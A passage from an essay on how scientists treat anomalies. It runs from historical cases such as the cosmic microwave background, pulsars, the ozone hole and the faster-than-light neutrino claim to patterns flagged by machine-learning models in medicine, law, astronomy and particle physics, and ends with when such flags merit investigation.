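| Atmosphere | Tilt the antenna, so that it looks through more air | The noise rose as expected for 2.3 kelvins of air overhead |
| Human activity | Point the antenna at New York City | The noise was no higher than the warmth of the ground would produce |
| Milky Way | Estimate its strength from measurements at other wavelengths | It should add only about 0.02 kelvins away from its bright band |
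| Antenna | Evict two pigeons, clean up their droppings and tape over the joints | The noise fell only slightly |
| Solar system | Observe for almost a year as the Earth moves around the Sun | The excess did not change |
| Particles from a nuclear test in 1962 | Wait for them to disperse | The excess did not fade |
| Ground | Move a transmitter around nearby and measure how much the antenna picks up | The ground's contribution was negligible |

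The tilting test works because the antenna points through twice as much air at 30 degrees above the horizon as it does straight up. Noise from the air should therefore double, from 2.3 kelvins to 4.6, but the excess stayed the same at every angle.

These tests ruled out every source Penzias and Wilson could think of, but they still did not know what the noise was. For some time they worked on measurements it did not affect. Then Penzias happened to mention it to another astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard of calculations by James Peebles at Princeton. Peebles reasoned that if the universe had once been extremely hot, faint radiation from that time should still fill it. The Princeton group was already building an instrument to look for this radiation.

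The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson reported an excess of about 3.5 kelvins and left cosmology out of their paper, partly because they thought the measurement might remain valid even if the theory proved wrong. The theory also predicted that the radiation would be equally strong in every direction and that its strength at different wavelengths would match a single temperature. By mid-1966, astronomers had found a temperature close to 3 kelvins at wavelengths from 21 centimetres down to 2.6 millimetres. Some of the evidence was decades old. In the early 1940s, an astronomer had used records of light absorbed by molecules between the stars to work out that the molecules were at about 2.3 kelvins, but nobody had known what was warming them.

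### Pulses from the stars and from a kitchen

In 1967, Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a graduate student at Cambridge, examined about 30 metres of paper chart a day from a new radio telescope. In a 1977 speech, she recalled noticing a small patch of "scruff" that looked like neither a twinkling radio source nor ordinary interference. A faster recording showed a series of pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, at first thought they must be man-made, since no known star varied so quickly.

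But the signal returned about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do. Over three months that is about six hours, so a source on Earth would have had to keep the same schedule as the stars. Other astronomers work on that schedule, but none that Hewish asked was running anything that could explain the pulses. A second telescope also detected them, which ruled out a fault in the first.

The pulses also arrived slightly later at lower frequencies, as radio waves do after crossing the thin gas between the stars, and the delay suggested a distance of about 200 light years. The group considered whether the pulses came from a transmitter on another planet. The planet's orbit around its star should have made the pulse rate rise and fall, but Hewish found only the change caused by the Earth's motion. In December, Bell found a second source in another part of the sky, which made a signal from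 another civilisation still less likely.

By the end of 1968, astronomers had found a source in the Crab Nebula that pulsed 30 times a second and was gradually slowing down. This strongly supported the idea that the pulses came from rotating neutron stars, the extremely dense remnants of exploded stars.

A later discovery was harder to separate from interference. In 2007, Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a radio burst lasting less than 5 thousandths of a second, found in old recordings from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Its delay at low frequencies was too long for the gas in our galaxy to have caused, so the burst seemed to come from far beyond the galaxy. This delay varies with the inverse square of the frequency. If a burst arrives 0.69 seconds late at 1.5 gigahertz, it should arrive 0.69 × (1.5/1.2)², or about 1.08 seconds, late at 1.2 gigahertz.

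In 2011, Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues described 16 signals recorded by the same telescope that swept through the frequencies in a similar way to Lorimer's burst. These had to come from nearby, because they appeared in all 13 of the receiver's beams, which point at different patches of sky. Some astronomers began to doubt Lorimer's burst as well.

Emily Petroff and colleagues found the source of the look-alikes in 2015. A new interference monitor showed that three of them coincided with emissions near 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency microwave ovens use. The researchers then reproduced the signals by opening an oven on the site before it had finished heating, while the telescope pointed in a suitable direction.

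The oven did not explain Lorimer's burst. Astronomers later traced a repeating source of such bursts to a galaxy about three billion light years away, and in 2020 they detected a similar burst from a neutron star in our galaxy. An artefact can therefore closely resemble a real signal without explaining it. Finding the oven gave researchers a good reason to retest the earlier burst and something specific to compare it with.

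### The ozone hole and the satellite's flags

In May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in ozone above Halley Bay, their station in Antarctica. In 1983, the October value had fallen below 200 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone less than two millimetres thick. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the loss first.

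Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the usual explanation, that NASA had told its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two of the NASA scientists involved, dispute this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Their software estimated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) gives the cutoff as 180 units. The flagged readings did not enter the normal results but stayed in the record.

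In mid-1984, the satellite team processed the data from October 1983 and noticed the unusual number of flags. They first suspected that the satellite was faulty, since it was well past its intended lifetime, but soon ruled this out. They then compared its readings with those of a trusted ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units, a normal value far above the satellite's.

The ground readings turned out to be wrong, apparently because the instrument's operators had read the wrong channels. When new measurements from the South Pole agreed with the satellite's low readings in October 1984, the team accepted them. In December they submitted a summary of their findings to a conference planned for the following August.

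That summary is good evidence for their account, because they submitted it five months before the British paper appeared. In an interview that a reader quoted beneath Schmidt's article, Farman said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking at it, but also that NASA knew about the loss by roughly January 1985. The accounts therefore agree that the software had flagged the readings and that NASA knew of them before the British paper, but differ on how quickly anyone paid attention.

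Other warnings had little effect. In October 1983, one of Farman's colleagues wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values. Someone there forwarded the letter to a colleague who measured ozone by other means, and the satellite data would not be processed for months anyway. In 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference, but they received little notice.

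Schmidt concludes that poor communication delayed the discovery more than faith in software did. This seems right, although the flags contributed to the poor communication by keeping the low values out of the results other researchers normally saw.

The cause took longer to establish. Farman and colleagues suspected chlorine from industrial chemicals, while others proposed rising air or the solar cycle. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided the decisive evidence for chlorine.

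### A loose cable, dust and a run of luck

In September 2011, physicists at OPERA, a detector in Italy, reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 thousandths of a second to cover the 730 kilometres between them, so the neutrinos seemed to have travelled 0.0025% faster than light.

Neutrinos detected in 1987 had already given a reason to doubt OPERA's result. They came from an exploding star and reached the Earth only a few hours before its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. However, they had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so they did not rule out the result.

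The physicists had spent months looking for mistakes and had asked others to check their work. They repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of neutrinos, which made the departure times clearer, and got the same answer. But the new test relied on the same timing system. They later found that a badly connected optical fibre had delayed the signal that set their clock, and that a smaller fault had partly offset the error. Measurements from ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, showed that the neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error.

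In March 2014, the researchers who ran BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that they had found a faint swirling pattern in the cosmic microwave background. They took it as a trace of gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe. Dust in our galaxy can produce a similar pattern, but it brightens at higher frequencies. BICEP2 had observed at a single frequency, so the researchers had to estimate the dust's contribution from other information. Measurements by the Planck satellite at higher frequencies showed more dust than they had assumed. When the two teams combined their data in early 2015, they found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The pattern was real, as Mercury's excess motion was, but it had a different source.

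In 1998, two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing and found that it was speeding up. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues write that the teams and their critics checked for dust, calibration errors and biased samples before physicists accepted the result.

The 2015 excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider seemed more trustworthy because two detectors recorded it at about the same energy, though one recorded it more weakly. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it before it disappeared in the larger dataset of August 2016. Nobody found a fault in either detector. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues mention an even stronger case from 2003, when evidence for a particle called the pentaquark reached 4.6 standard deviations but then failed to replicate.

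More data from the same equipment was enough to show that the photon excess was due to chance. In the other two cases, more data of the same kind would only have made the wrong results look more precise. OPERA's physicists needed an independent timing system to expose their error, and BICEP2's needed measurements at a different frequency.

### What ordinary laboratories find

The anomalies behind the discoveries of Neptune, pulsars and the ozone hole are famous because they led to discoveries, so they cannot show how often anomalies do, or that scientists should investigate every one. The well-known errors are unrepresentative too, since people remember them for how much they would have changed if they had been right. Histories of science seldom mention ordinary errors, such as a contaminated sample or a badly set thermometer.

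The psychologist Kevin Dunbar collected less selective evidence by attending the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues counted what happened in 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments.

| Outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|
| All results | 417 |
| Results that conflicted with the scientists' predictions | 223 |
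| … that the scientists first blamed on the method | 196 |
| … that they first explained by theory | 27 |
| … that they followed up | 154 |
| Unexpected results that recurred | 84 |
| … that the scientists then explained by theory | 51 |
| … that they still blamed on the method | 33 |

More than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists initially blamed 88% of these on problems with the method, such as the wrong incubation temperature, and explained in interviews that such mistakes were common. But they followed up 69% of the unexpected results, and when a result recurred, they became much more willing to change their theories. Fewer than a quarter of the unexpected results both recurred and received a theoretical explanation.

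That fraction is not a rate of discovery, because the study recorded the scientists' explanations without establishing which were correct. The scientists also chose which results to follow up, so some of the 69 they dropped may have been real. Many of the experiments tested new methods, which probably made technical faults more common than elsewhere.

Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed 32 students 40 cases each of people who had taken a red or a blue pill. At first, the students responded less to strong evidence that the red pill caused happiness if they had read that it had no plausible way of doing so. After all 40 cases, the plausibility of the theory no longer made a significant difference to how strongly they responded.

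Scientists can pay close attention to an anomaly even when they initially doubt it. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers working together and a physicist working alone as they analysed their own data. The scientists noticed 13 anomalies in 68 minutes. Shortly after noticing an anomaly, they referred back to it more than three times as often as to an expected pattern. Three people are too few to establish how scientists in general behave, but the scientists in Dunbar's laboratories also gave anomalies a good deal of attention, even while doubting most of them.

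### Reasons to wait

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, defended this caution in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that every theory always conflicts with some observations, and that a scientist who stopped to examine each conflict would rarely finish anything important. Scientists eventually resolve most conflicts through ordinary work within the theory.

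One of Kuhn's examples is the Moon's orbit. The point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth moves around the orbit, and for about sixty years Newton's theory seemed to predict only half of the observed motion. Some mathematicians, including Alexis Clairaut, proposed changing the law of gravity. Around 1750, Clairaut showed that the law was right and that the discrepancy came from calculations that were too rough.

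Astronomers showed the same patience with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and this didn't delay a solution, because they had no better theory to adopt before 1915. But waiting can become a habit. Kuhn thought an anomaly deserved more attention if it challenged a theory's basic principles, stood in the way of something practical, or had long resisted experts' best efforts.

*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) lists seven ways people respond to an anomaly, several of which set it aside. The responses differ in whether people accept the data, explain them and change their theory.

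| Response | Do they accept the data? | Do they explain the data? | Do they change the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | no | no | no | Physicists stopped mentioning old reports that hot water can freeze faster than cold |
| Reject | no | they explain why the data are wrong | no | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft each dismissed the other's measurements of electric charge |
| Exclude | yes, or undecided | no | no | Most nineteenth-century theorists left the jittering of tiny particles in water to other fields |
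| Hold in abeyance | yes | not yet | no | André-Marie Ampère waited over two years to explain one of his own experiments |
| Reinterpret | yes | yes | no | Some geologists attributed a layer rich in iridium to seepage from the rock above, not to a meteor |
| Change a minor part | yes | yes | partly | A critic of Galileo accepted the Moon's mountains but enclosed them in a smooth, transparent crystal |
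| Change the core | yes | yes | yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, for Lavoisier's theory of oxygen |

Each of these responses is sometimes right. Le Verrier changed a minor part of the accepted picture by adding a planet to save Newton's law, which was right for Uranus but wrong for Mercury. OPERA's physicists were right to eventually reject their own data.

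An outsider may find it hard to tell whether scientists are ignoring an anomaly or holding it in abeyance, since either way they may do nothing about it for years. In practice, holding it in abeyance requires them to keep the data. Farman complained about NASA but credited it with not deleting the flagged readings, which let its scientists go back and map the ozone hole.

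## What happened when flagged patterns were followed up

Researchers have followed up some of the unexpected results that trained networks have produced in medicine, law, astronomy and physics. A few led to patterns that people can now see and measure for themselves. Others are real but poorly explained, and some came from the way hospitals mark their X-rays. The published cases, like the famous anomalies in the history of science, are a selection, so they don't show how often a flagged pattern is worth pursuing.

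### Pain that doctors' grades missed

Doctors grade worn knee joints from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays receive the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse, or the grades miss some of the damage.

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict from X-rays the pain a patient reported, rather than the grade a doctor would give. A network trained to imitate the grades would have missed whatever doctors miss. The researchers trained their network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

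| Measure of damage taken into account | Remaining gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points out of 100 | – |
| Doctors' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The researchers then checked for more mundane explanations. The score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, so the network had not simply inferred race. They also found no sign that the network relied on a particular clinic or on flaws in the images. When they removed Black patients from the training data, the network explained much less of the gap.

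The result suggests that much of the unexplained pain has a cause that is visible in a knee X-ray. The researchers could not identify the features the network used, so the result doesn't show what that cause is. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the doctors' grade. The researchers estimated that using its score would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but they could not test whether those patients would benefit.

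Doctors can act on an unexplained flag if a different test can check it. In a Swedish trial, an AI system scored mammograms that radiologists had already cleared. Researchers invited women with the highest 6.9% of scores to take part and gave a random half of the participants an extra MRI scan. Mattie Salim and colleagues reported in 2024 that 559 scans found 36 cancers (about 64 per 1,000). An earlier trial that selected women with very dense breasts found 16.5 per 1,000.

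The scan found no cancer in most of the flagged women, but the flags were clearly worth checking. They aren't evidence that the system had discovered a new sign of cancer, because they also depended on a woman's general risk and how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour.

### A slur in the heartbeat

Cardiologists have studied electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for more than a century. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning sign in ECGs that apparently nobody had described before. The researchers matched ECGs from a region of Sweden with death certificates and trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year, and the network led them to the sign. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the abnormal rhythms that cause such deaths. Doctors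 decide who needs one mainly from an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat.

The researchers set aside 40% of the data and did not open it until a journal had provisionally accepted their paper. In that data, when a recording that preceded a sudden death was paired with one that did not, the network gave the first a higher risk 87% of the time. It flagged 2.2% of the recordings as high risk, and 7.0% of these preceded a sudden death. The rate was 4.6% for patients with a poor ultrasound result, and most of the patients the network flagged were not in this group.

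| Who was at high risk | Sudden deaths within a year |
|---|---|
| High risk by both the network and ultrasound | 10.7% |
| High risk by the network, with a normal or missing ultrasound result | 6.4% |
| High risk by ultrasound but not by the network | 3.4% |

These figures also imply that the flagged group contained only about a quarter of the recordings that preceded a sudden death.

The network also worked in other countries without further training. In a Californian health system, it predicted the dangerous rhythms that cause sudden death. A hospital in Taiwan provided a more specific test because its staff had investigated why each patient's heart had stopped. The network ranked patients above a randomly chosen control in 77% of pairs when the cause was an abnormal rhythm, but in only 58% when it was something else, such as lung failure, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.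 A network that merely detected poor health should have done well in both groups.

To find out what the network was responding to, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a second network to generate ECGs. The second network started with a real low-risk recording and changed it step by step to raise the first network's estimate of risk. Two real patients' recordings differ in many irrelevant ways, but this method leaves most of a recording unchanged, so the relevant changes are easier to see.

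Several of the changes were familiar signs of heart disease, but one was not. In one of the 12 ECG views, the main wave fell from its peak in a slur, without the usual sharp dip at the end. The researchers could then measure the slur without either network, for instance by averaging the size of the voltage changes from one moment to the next. A sharp wave with values of 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and 0 from its peak onward has an average change of 0.6, while a slurred wave with values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has an average change of 0.33.

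Smaller changes predicted more sudden deaths in Sweden and more dangerous rhythms in the United States, even after the researchers adjusted for standard ECG measurements. The effect was similar in Taiwan, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. This is good evidence that the slur is a real warning sign rather than an artifact of the second network.

The cause of the slur is less certain. The electrical signal could be breaking up as it passes through scarred muscle. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint, widespread scarring, but that nobody has confirmed the scarring with biopsies.

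It is also too early to use the network to choose who receives a defibrillator. High-risk patients who already had one died suddenly 54% less often than expected, but doctors had chosen who received them, and those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways. The same calculation for patients with poor ultrasound results gave a 67.5% reduction. This falls within the 50–88% range from randomised trials, which makes the method more credible. Only a randomised trial can establish whether defibrillators prevent sudden death in the patients the network flags.

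### Faces that judges jail

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the ECG study, had earlier used a similar method to study judges. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) examined decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk a defendant poses. The researchers trained a network to predict the decisions from more than 50,000 arrests in one North Carolina county.

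The police photograph alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that the full model could predict. The network used the photograph to rate how likely each defendant was to be jailed. Judges jailed the quarter with the highest ratings 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. The network was predicting judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour. Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained little of its success.

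Ludwig and Mullainathan then altered photographs to raise or lower the network's predicted chance of jail. They worried that they might read their own ideas into the results, so they paid members of the public to guess which of two altered faces had the higher prediction. With feedback, the participants' accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When the researchers asked how the faces differed, many participants independently said that one looked better groomed.

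The researchers then made new pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming, and people named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face. Other participants rated real photographs for both features. Judges had jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

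It is still unclear whether grooming and face shape influence judges or only correlate with something else that does. In an experiment, people playing the role of a judge were more likely to jail defendants whose photographs researchers had randomly altered to look less groomed or thinner-faced. This shows an effect on ordinary people making hypothetical decisions, but real judges may behave differently.

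As with the surprising headlines, the features were familiar and only their link to the outcome was new. The feature in the ECG study was a little less familiar. Cardiologists had no name for that particular slur, but they could describe it in ordinary words as soon as they saw it.

### Sex in the retina and race in the chest

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye doctors could not do this and had no reason to think it was possible.

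Parsa Delavari and colleagues later worked out part of the explanation. In work they described in 2023, they studied images that highlighted what mattered to a similar network and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these held up in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine held up again in another. For example, men's retinas on average had longer blood vessels with more branches, and were darker around the optic nerve. After the researchers taught these signs to 26 eye doctors, the doctors' guesses about a patient's sex improved from chance to well above it.

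Testing each idea on new photographs reduced the risk that some of the many guesses would seem right by chance. But average differences don't show how much of the network's accuracy they explain, or why the eyes differ.

Another result is more troubling and less fully explained. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, although radiologists could not. Differences in body size, disease and breast density did not explain their accuracy. The networks still worked after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that experts could no longer tell they were X-rays.

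In 2024, William Lotter found that some of the signal came from how hospitals took and processed the images. Changing the contrast or how much of the chest was in view altered the networks' predictions about race. Adjusting for such differences also narrowed the gap between patient groups in how often a diagnostic network missed disease. At least part of the pattern is therefore an artefact that a network can use as a shortcut, though it may also have sources in the body. Either way, people need to know about the pattern, because a medical network could treat patients differently by race without being given their race.

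### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported excellent results. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that these results could be misleading because the X-rays of infected patients often came from different collections than those of uninfected patients. Anything that distinguished the collections therefore predicted the disease.

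Suppose 95% of the infected patients' X-rays have a letter "R" in one typeface and 95% of the uninfected patients' X-rays have it in another. A network that relied only on the typeface would be right 95% of the time on new images from the same collections. At a hospital that used one typeface for everyone, it would do no better than guessing.

The three researchers trained networks that did almost perfectly on images from the original collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. They then used a generative network to alter X-rays so that those the classifier saw as infected looked uninfected to it, and the reverse. This changed parts of the lungs, but also the letters that technicians place beside the body, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The technique that made the slur in ECGs visible can also expose shortcuts, because it shows whatever a network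 relies on. People still have to judge whether that has anything to do with the disease.

### Odd galaxies

The networks in these medical and legal studies learned to make predictions, and the unexpected patterns were a by-product. Astronomers have also built systems to look for oddities directly. They need these systems because the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should detect over 10 million changes in the sky every night, far more than people could inspect.

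Lochner (2026), in *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning*, reviews the anomaly-detection system Astronomaly. The system describes each object by a set of features, scores how unusual the object is, and shows the highest-scoring ones to an astronomer. The astronomer rates how interesting they are, and the system uses these ratings to reorder the rest. In data from a South African radio telescope, Astronomaly led researchers to a lopsided ring of radio emission that resembles no known source. The ring's origin is still unknown, but it may be the remnant of a merger between two enormous black holes.

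Lochner argues that "anomalous is not the same as interesting". Many objects that are rare in the data are image faults, which astronomers don't want to see. More surprisingly, a search for outliers can also miss interesting objects. When researchers described galaxies by simple measurements of their shape, most of the ones that volunteers had called odd lay at the edges of the data, where such a search would find them. Features from a deep network grouped similar galaxies together better, but they placed many of the odd ones in the middle of the data, where the search would miss them because they had many close neighbours.

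A newer version of the system therefore learns from a few ratings what the astronomer finds interesting and looks for more of it, instead of looking for rarity. This is more efficient, and Lochner expects it to suggest some objects that the astronomer would not have thought of. But it also makes the search depend more on what people already care about. Even the older approach depends on which features people choose. If they choose only shape, for instance, it will never flag a galaxy for its colour.

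In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) searched the Hubble Space Telescope archive with another system that learns from examples. They began with three pictures of young stars surrounded by discs of dust seen from the side. As the system found other strange objects, they added them to the training examples.

| Stage of the search | Number |
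|---|---|
| Small images from the archive | 99.6 million |
| Labelled images in the final training set | 1,400, of which 375 showed anomalies |
| Highest-scoring images that the researchers inspected | 5,000 |
| New anomalies they reported | 1,176 |
| … merging or interacting galaxies | 417 |
| … "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas | 18 |

The system went through the whole archive in two to three days. Dividing the 1,176 new objects by the 5,000 images would not give a success rate, because the other images included known anomalies and repeated pictures of the same object. "New" means the researchers found no earlier publication about the object. They classified many objects by appearance alone, so two galaxies that seem to be colliding may lie in the same direction at different distances. The paper also gives two different counts of new candidate gravitational lenses (galaxies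 whose gravity bends the light of others behind them), 86 in one place and 138 in another.

O'Ryan and Gómez found no new examples of the dusty discs they were originally looking for, partly because such discs are rare in the images they used. They mainly found many more examples of already known kinds of object. These are useful because some of those kinds had few known members, but they are a different sort of discovery from the strange radio ring.

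### Searching for particles nobody has predicted

Particle physicists usually look for a particle that a theory predicts. In recent years, they have also trained networks to look for collisions that are unusual in any way. Physicists at ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, reported such a search in 2023. Their network learned to compress the record of a collision into a few numbers and rebuild it. Because it had learned from ordinary collisions, it should rebuild unusual ones badly. The physicists selected the collisions with the largest errors and looked for an excess of them at any particular mass, but found no significant one.

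In 2024, physicists at CMS, another of the collider's detectors, reported using several methods of this kind to search pairs of particle sprays. They found no significant excess either.

These results make some kinds of new particle less likely but leave many possibilities open. The searches could find only particles that produced enough unusual collisions, and both looked for an excess at a particular mass, which not every new phenomenon would cause. The equipment also discards most collisions before anyone can analyse them. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, write that detectors at the collider produce about a petabyte of data a second and keep only some hundreds of megabytes. Keeping 300 megabytes, for example, would mean keeping less than a millionth of the data. Physicists have to decide in advance which collisions to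 keep, and a network can't find anomalies in the ones that are discarded.

Boge and de Regt also discuss evidence that networks can learn useful physical quantities that they weren't given. In 2018, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produced a new particle from ordinary ones, without giving it the particle's mass. They then weighted the collisions so that every mass counted equally. If 20 collisions had one mass and 80 had another, for instance, each of the 20 would count for 1/20 and each of the 80 for 1/80. The network then did very badly, so it had apparently been calculating the mass from other measurements.

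As with the pendulum network, the researchers could check this only because they already knew which quantity to look for. Boge and de Regt conclude that networks are unlikely to discover new phenomena reliably without a good deal of theory, and that combining networks with theory is more realistic.

### A game against a theory

One way around this difficulty is to use a network to find cases where a theory fails, without first working out what the network has learned. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) follow the example of the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 devised a pair of choices to challenge expected utility theory.

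| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| B | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Expected utility theory holds that people give each outcome a value *u*, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results and choose the option with the higher total. In both choices, option 1 beats option 2 by the same amount:

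0.11 *u*($1 million) − 0.10 *u*($5 million) − 0.01 *u*(nothing).

A person who prefers option 1 in choice A should therefore also prefer option 1 in choice B, however much they value money. But many people choose option 1 in A and option 2 in B. Allais's example helped persuade economists to look for other theories.

Mullainathan and Rambachan automated the search for such examples as a game between two programs. A "falsifier" proposes a few choices, and a trained network, *g*, predicts how people would respond to them. The other program plays for the theory. It looks for the function *f*, among all the functions *F* that the theory allows, that comes closest to the network's predictions. The falsifier tries to make even this best fit as bad as possible:

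max over *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of [ min over *f* in *F* of the average of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *g*(*x*ᵢ)) ],

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the proposed choices and *L* measures the error on each.

Suppose the network predicts that 80% of people will take option 1 in choice A and 30% in choice B. In a simple version of the theory, the share depends only on the difference in expected utility, which is the same in both choices, so the theory must predict the same share for both. Its best prediction is 55%, which differs from the network's by 25 percentage points in each choice. If the falsifier proposed two choices with predicted shares of 55% and 54%, the theory could fit them almost perfectly and the falsifier would gain little.

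The researchers also developed a second method, which starts from one choice and looks for similar choices that the theory must treat as equivalent but the network does not.

The researchers first tested their methods on simulated choices, where they knew which anomalies to expect, and the methods found them. They then trained a network on people's real decisions about nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries. The methods again produced well-known anomalies, including ones like Allais's, and several kinds the researchers could not find in earlier work. When they offered some of the generated choices to new participants, with real money at stake, people violated the theory about as often as they do in Allais's example.

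The new participants were essential because the falsifier searches for cases where the network and the theory disagree, and in some of these the network will be wrong, much as adversarial examples exploit a classifier's mistakes. The method is useful because it turns an opaque disagreement into a few questions that anyone can put to real people. Mullainathan and Rambachan describe their experiment as preliminary. The method also needs a theory precise enough for a program to work out what it allows. Economics and physics often have such theories, but medicine usually doesn't.

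### Whether assumptions limit discovery

Philosophers disagree about how new the findings of such systems can be. In 2020, Emanuele Ratti argued that machine learning in molecular biology can extend existing theory but cannot change the concepts it rests on. Biologists use their existing concepts to write the labels a network learns from, or to interpret the groups it finds in unlabelled data. They also use existing theory to decide whether an unexpected result is reliable, so they are likely to reject one that conflicts with that theory. Boge has similarly argued that networks could prompt a radical change in concepts, but only if people with the right unusual ideas were there to interpret the networks.

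Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that a label can identify something without explaining it. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. The labels recorded where aftershocks had happened, but not why. The network ranked a place with an aftershock above a place without one in 85% of pairs, compared with 58% for a leading theory. The researchers then found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions.

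In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers, which makes the network itself look less impressive. But their result supports Champion's point in a way, because the network's main contribution was to show that a much better theory was possible. Champion counts this as an important kind of novelty even when no concept changes. Another kind is making people aware of a possibility they had never considered, as the study of judges did.

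A program can also surprise its designers with an arrangement of familiar parts. In 2017, Mario Krenn and colleagues described a search program, not a trained network, that had looked for arrangements of laboratory equipment that would produce linked particles of light. With two crystals that could each produce three-dimensional links, the researchers expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found an arrangement that gave ten. They had overlooked the possibility that both crystals might fire together.

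*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) criticises the opposite view, that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without any theory. Researchers always rely on assumptions when they choose a problem, collect data, design a model and judge its results. Andrews argues that those who ignore this tend to mistake artefacts of their method for discoveries. The success of the COVID-19 networks, for example, seemed meaningful only until people asked where the X-rays had come from.

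Champion and Andrews could both be right, because assumptions can determine which questions a system can answer without determining the answers. Pierson and colleagues assumed that an X-ray might contain information about pain, but this did not guarantee that the information would explain more of the gap than doctors' grades did. Ratti's argument about reliability is harder to answer when existing theory is the only way to check a result. But researchers could check the slur in the ECG against deaths and dangerous heart rhythms in other countries before anyone knew what caused it.

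## When to dismiss a flag and when to investigate

Some of the researchers who followed up a model's flags made real discoveries, but nobody can follow up every flag. It is reasonable to ignore a typical one, because it is probably false and the time could go to something else. In 1903 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained in *Lowell Lecture VIII* that hypotheses arrive in a flood, while testing even one takes a great deal of time, energy and money.

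People also see patterns in noise. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) shows readers a graph, asks how many peaks it contains, then explains that the data are random and flat. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes an early test of this weakness, in which a program hid a physicist's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no new particle. The first physicist to use it picked two simulated graphs as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

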